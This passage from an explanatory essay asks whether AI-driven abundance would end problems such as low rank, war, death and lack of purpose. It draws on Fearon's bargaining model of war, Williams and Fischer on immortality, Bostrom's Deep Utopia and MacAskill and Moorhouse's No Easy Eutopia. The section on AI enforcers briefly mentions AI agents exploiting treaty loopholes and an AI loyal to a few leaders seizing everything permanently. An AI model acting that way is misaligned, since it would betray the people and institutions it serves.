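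Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed this in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in rich countries are more satisfied with their lives than people in poor ones, by about as much as comparisons of rich and poor people within a country would predict. That would make *b* much more important than *c*. They acknowledged that the United States was an exception. Easterlin replied that over periods of ten years or more, happiness doesn't rise more in countries that grow faster.

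People may also get used to being rich. A 1978 study by Philip Brickman and colleagues found that 22 lottery winners were not significantly happier than their neighbours. A larger study of more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players, published in 2020, found that winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the effect on their day-to-day happiness was smaller. But lottery winners become richer than other people as well as richer than before, so these studies can't show how much each change affects happiness.

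If Stevenson and Wolfers are right, each doubling of income adds about the same amount of satisfaction. Going from $2,000 to $64,000 a year takes five doublings, and becoming a thousand times richer takes about ten. Abundance would then bring a large gain, though nobody has data on a whole society that rich. The formula also gives no income at which people stop wanting more.

### Why rational governments might still fight

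Countries fight over security, territory and influence, so an abundance of goods wouldn't necessarily end war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments that know war is costly don't agree beforehand on roughly the terms that fighting would produce.

In his example, two countries are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each country $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each country, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than $30. In general, if country A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B shares *c*ᴀ and *c*ʙ of the prize, both prefer to war any deal that gives A a share between *p* − *c*ᴀ and *p* + *c*ʙ.

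Greater wealth doesn't automatically make a deal easier to find. If the prize grows to $10,000 and war still costs each side $20, a deal is better than war for both only if each gets between $4,980 and $5,020. So an economy full of robots could make war more tempting if robots also made fighting cheaper, unless the war would destroy much of what the two sides were fighting over.

Rational governments can miss such deals because each has private information about its own strength. If both are sure of winning, each values war at $80, and $100 isn't enough to satisfy both. They could compare their forces, but each has a reason to exaggerate. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* repeats a story that the Soviet Union flew the same planes over a parade more than once to make its air force look bigger.

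They can also fail to reach a deal because nobody can enforce it. This matters most when power is shifting. Suppose A and B dispute a territory that yields $1 billion a year forever, and both value next year's money at 90 percent of this year's, so the territory is worth $10 billion today. War costs each side $1 billion, and the winner keeps the whole territory. A's chance of winning is 40 percent this year, but new weapons will raise it to 80 percent from next year on.

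If B attacks now, it can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = $5 billion. If it waits, A can give it at most the full $1 billion this year. From next year, fighting would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = $1 billion to B, so A will offer only the $0.1 billion a year needed to match that. Those payments are worth $0.9 billion today, so waiting is worth at most $1.9 billion and B attacks.

Both sides would do better if B kept 60 percent of the revenue forever. That would be worth $6 billion to B and $4 billion to A, compared with $5 billion and $3 billion from war. A would gladly promise this today, but next year it would be strong enough to demand more. Fearon's general condition for B to attack is

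δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*ʙ(1 − δ)²

where δ is the weight on next year's money, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, and *c*ʙ is B's cost of war in years of revenue. In this example the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.01.

In Fearon's model, a state attacks a rising rival because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once the rival is stronger, not because it expects the rival to invade later. Fearon sees something similar in 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russia's army and Russia could not credibly promise restraint in the Balkans. He thinks this made Germany more willing to risk war, though it probably didn't cause the war by itself. His model leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from a war while others suffer its harms.

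### Could AI verify and enforce agreements?

AI could cause the sort of shift in power that Fearon describes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise is weak evidence, because a country with overwhelming power could ignore the damage to its reputation from breaking it. Even a perfect lie detector wouldn't fully solve the problem, because sincere leaders could later change their minds or lose office. Patell and Guest think credible restraint is more feasible when rivals are unsure whether such overwhelming power is possible, because a modest reassurance may then be enough to prevent an attack.

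*Freeing Thucydides*, a forum post that describes itself as speculative, argues optimistically that AI could be the missing enforcer. Rival countries would train an AI together, inspect it, and then give it control of their weapons under agreed rules. The AI could be imperfect as long as it was better than the alternative. In the example above, B would have no reason to attack if an AI made sure B got its 60 percent every year.

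AI might also make inspections easier. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites an argument that arms control often fails because checking whether a country has complied also reveals its other military secrets. An AI inspector could examine everything, report only whether the country had kept the agreement, and erase the rest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that people can't forget on purpose.

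However, each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with the inspector, and someone could rig the test for tampering too. LawAI's *Treaty-Following AI* also warns that AI agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the power to make binding promises "dual-use". An AI that can commit to keeping the peace could presumably commit just as firmly to carrying out a threat.

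More information doesn't always help. Two farmers might agree to share any losses from hail while neither knows whose field it will hit. If an AI tells them in advance, the lucky one has no reason to agree. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) constructs games in which a player is worse off because an AI is well informed. The AI could avoid the harm by saying nothing, but it can't credibly promise to stay silent once it knows the facts.

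Some prizes, such as a throne or a holy site, seem impossible to divide. Rivals could draw lots for them, but the loser might refuse to accept the result. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems. A trusted enforcer would therefore help here too.

So war between rational governments isn't logically inevitable. The dangerous period comes before anyone trusts the enforcer, when power may be shifting fastest. A commenter on *Freeing Thucydides* asked why that period wouldn't end "in fire" before anyone reached a deal. The post warns instead that an AI loyal to a few leaders could take everything from everyone else and make the arrangement permanent.

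### Death after aging ends

People whose bodies stayed at age 20 would still die from accidents and violence, after about 1,400 years on average. Safer transport and better surgery could make such deaths rarer, but people would have a real chance of never dying only if the risk kept falling. If it started at 0.07 percent a year and halved every century, the risks over all time would add up to 0.07 × 100 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 14 percent, and about 87 percent of people would live forever.

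Physics probably rules out living forever. The last stars will stop shining in about 100 trillion years, and a body can't run forever on a finite supply of energy. But that limit is so distant that it hardly matters to someone who is 80 today.

Some philosophers doubt that an endless life would be worth having. Bernard Williams made the best-known argument in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), named after a play by Karel Čapek. The play's heroine, Elina Makropulos, has taken an elixir of life and is 342 years old. Williams describes her state as one of "boredom, indifference, and coldness" (quoted in Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin, *Immortality and Boredom*, 2014). She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

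Williams thought Elina's problem was a general one. People want to go on living because they have particular desires, such as to finish a book or see a child grow up. If Elina's character stays the same, she will eventually have done everything that could matter to someone like her. If it changes enough for new things to keep appealing to her, Williams doubted that her later life would satisfy the desires she has now, which would leave her little reason to want that life.

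John Martin Fischer has replied that some pleasures don't wear out. A person may need to climb a certain mountain only once, but can enjoy music, food, sex or prayer repeatedly if they are suitably spaced out. On the podcast *Mortality Matters*, Sternberg interprets Fischer as saying that repetition can't use up the value of something good in itself. Fischer also objects that Williams asked too much of an endless life. According to Burley (2009), Williams required boredom to be unthinkable in such a life, and Fischer answers that nobody expects this of an ordinary one.

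Fischer's argument seems stronger. Williams claimed that boredom was unavoidable, but one character in a play, Elina, can't establish that. She also had to hide her age and watch everyone she loved grow old, which wouldn't happen if everyone had the elixir. But Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin argue only that immortality wouldn't necessarily be boring. Most people might still be tired of life after 10,000 years, and there is no evidence about anyone older than 122. Anyone who did tire of life could stop taking the treatment and age. Williams's worry is therefore a good reason to keep the treatment optional, but not to deny it to people who want it.

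### Purpose when AI can do everything better

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Nick Bostrom calls most literary utopias "shallow". People in them still get sick and goods are still scarce, but society handles these problems better. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom imagines a "post-instrumental" world, where no practical purpose requires human effort.

In Bostrom's world, losing paid work is a smaller change than losing the need to do other things for ourselves. A woman without a job can still bring up her children, get fit or learn Greek, but a machine might bring up the children better, a treatment could replace the gym, and an implant could supply the Greek. *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024) notes that AI could even enrich people's lives better than they could themselves.

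Bostrom suggests several things that could still make such a life good. The simplest are pleasure and rich experience, including the appreciation of beauty. Others are activities people do for their own sake, artificial purposes such as the aim of a game, and people's ties to one another and to their traditions, which Shortform's *PDF Summary* calls "social and cultural significance".

Games and social ties are the most interesting of these because their goals require a particular person's effort. A climber who wants to reach a summit on foot can't take a helicopter. If a grandmother wants her grandson to sing at her birthday party, a better singer can't replace him. AI can't achieve such goals for people, however capable it becomes.

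Chess is encouraging evidence that people will keep playing games that machines play better. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and 25 years later the largest chess website had more than 100 million members. But chess players also have jobs, families and illnesses, so their experience can't show whether games alone would be enough for a meaningful life. A surgeon who has spent 30 years saving lives might find golf a poor replacement for that work.

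Unemployment today is an imperfect guide to a world without work, since people who lose their jobs also lose income and standing. The economist Andrew Clark found in British data that unemployment hurts people less when more of those around them are also out of work. This suggests that some of the misery comes from comparison with others and might disappear if nobody had a job.

Calum Chace, a writer on AI, doubts that we will ever run out of problems, because solving each challenge in the past has revealed new ones. Deutsch would agree. Their argument makes a world without problems seem less likely, but new problems wouldn't guarantee people a role, since AI might be better than people at solving those too.

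### Changing people instead of the world

Bostrom also assumes that human nature would become fully malleable. People could then remove their envy or boredom without changing their circumstances. The table shows how much that would help.

| Problem | Could it end for everyone, with people as they are? | Would changing people's desires end it? | Why some deny that it's a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
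| Low rank | No, because one person's rise is another's fall | The distress could end, but the ranking would remain | Rivalry can spur people to achieve things |
| War | Possibly, with an enforcer everyone trusts | Largely, if nobody wanted power over others | Some people consider certain wars just |
| Death | People could postpone it for a very long time | No, though they might stop fearing it | Some think a life needs an end |
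| Boredom | Perhaps, if some pleasures never wear out | Yes | Boredom can push people to try something new |
| Lack of purpose | Perhaps, through games and ties to others | Yes | Many people would enjoy having nothing they must do |

Changing people's desires may make them feel better without improving their lives. Most people would say that a prisoner who took a pill and stopped wanting to leave was still badly off. Others would disagree because they judge a life by how it feels to the person living it. Parents or governments might also choose desires for children who couldn't consent. A superintelligence could predict the results of each choice, but nobody could determine which life is better from those predictions alone.

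### Why abundance might fall far short of the best future

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think such disagreements could matter enormously. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who live in peace and can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They argue that even this world could miss out on most of the value humanity might have achieved.

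A world of plenty could contain vast numbers of digital minds that people own like software. If those minds matter morally, owning them might be a terrible wrong. Or people might fill the future with beings who feel constant bliss but have no friendships, knowledge or freedom. That would be a triumph if only feelings matter, but close to a total loss if the other things matter too. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to know the right answers, but they argue that often no option would turn out well on every reasonable moral view.

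They measure the value of futures with gambles. One future is more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first, with human extinction otherwise, is preferable to getting the second for certain. A "mostly-great" future has at least half the value of the best future that humanity could realistically achieve.

They also give a toy model that calculates the value of the future by multiplying several scores between 0 and 1. Their figures correspond to five scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere in that range. A future that scores 1 on four of them and 0.1 on the fifth has an average score of 0.82 but a value of 0.1. In this model, the average future is worth about 0.03 and the best realistic one about 0.48. Only about 1.5 percent of futures reach half the value of the best realistic one.

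The model shows how one flaw could spoil an otherwise good future, but its numbers depend on the assumption that the scores are random and unrelated. A society that treats digital minds well would probably get other moral questions right too, and people would be trying to raise all the scores. If each score were 0.9, the future's value would be 0.59, which is higher than the value of the best realistic future under the random model.

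Moorhouse and MacAskill's view also implies gambles that are hard to accept. If they are right, they say, a 60 percent chance of a near-best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction would be better than being certain of any one of many futures that seem wonderful. Most people would surely choose the wonderful future, and Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious.

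Their argument is mainly about missed opportunities. A common-sense utopia would have no wars and no unnecessary suffering, and most people who ask whether a singularity would end humanity's major problems would count that as a yes. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse similarly warns against thinking of a future as barren just because it achieves a tiny fraction of what was possible.

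*Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* describes his proposal to aim for "viatopia" rather than for one ideal society. Viatopia is a temporary state of society from which people could find their way to a near-best future. MacAskill is unsure how much anyone can do now to bring that about, and calls this the strongest argument against his approach.
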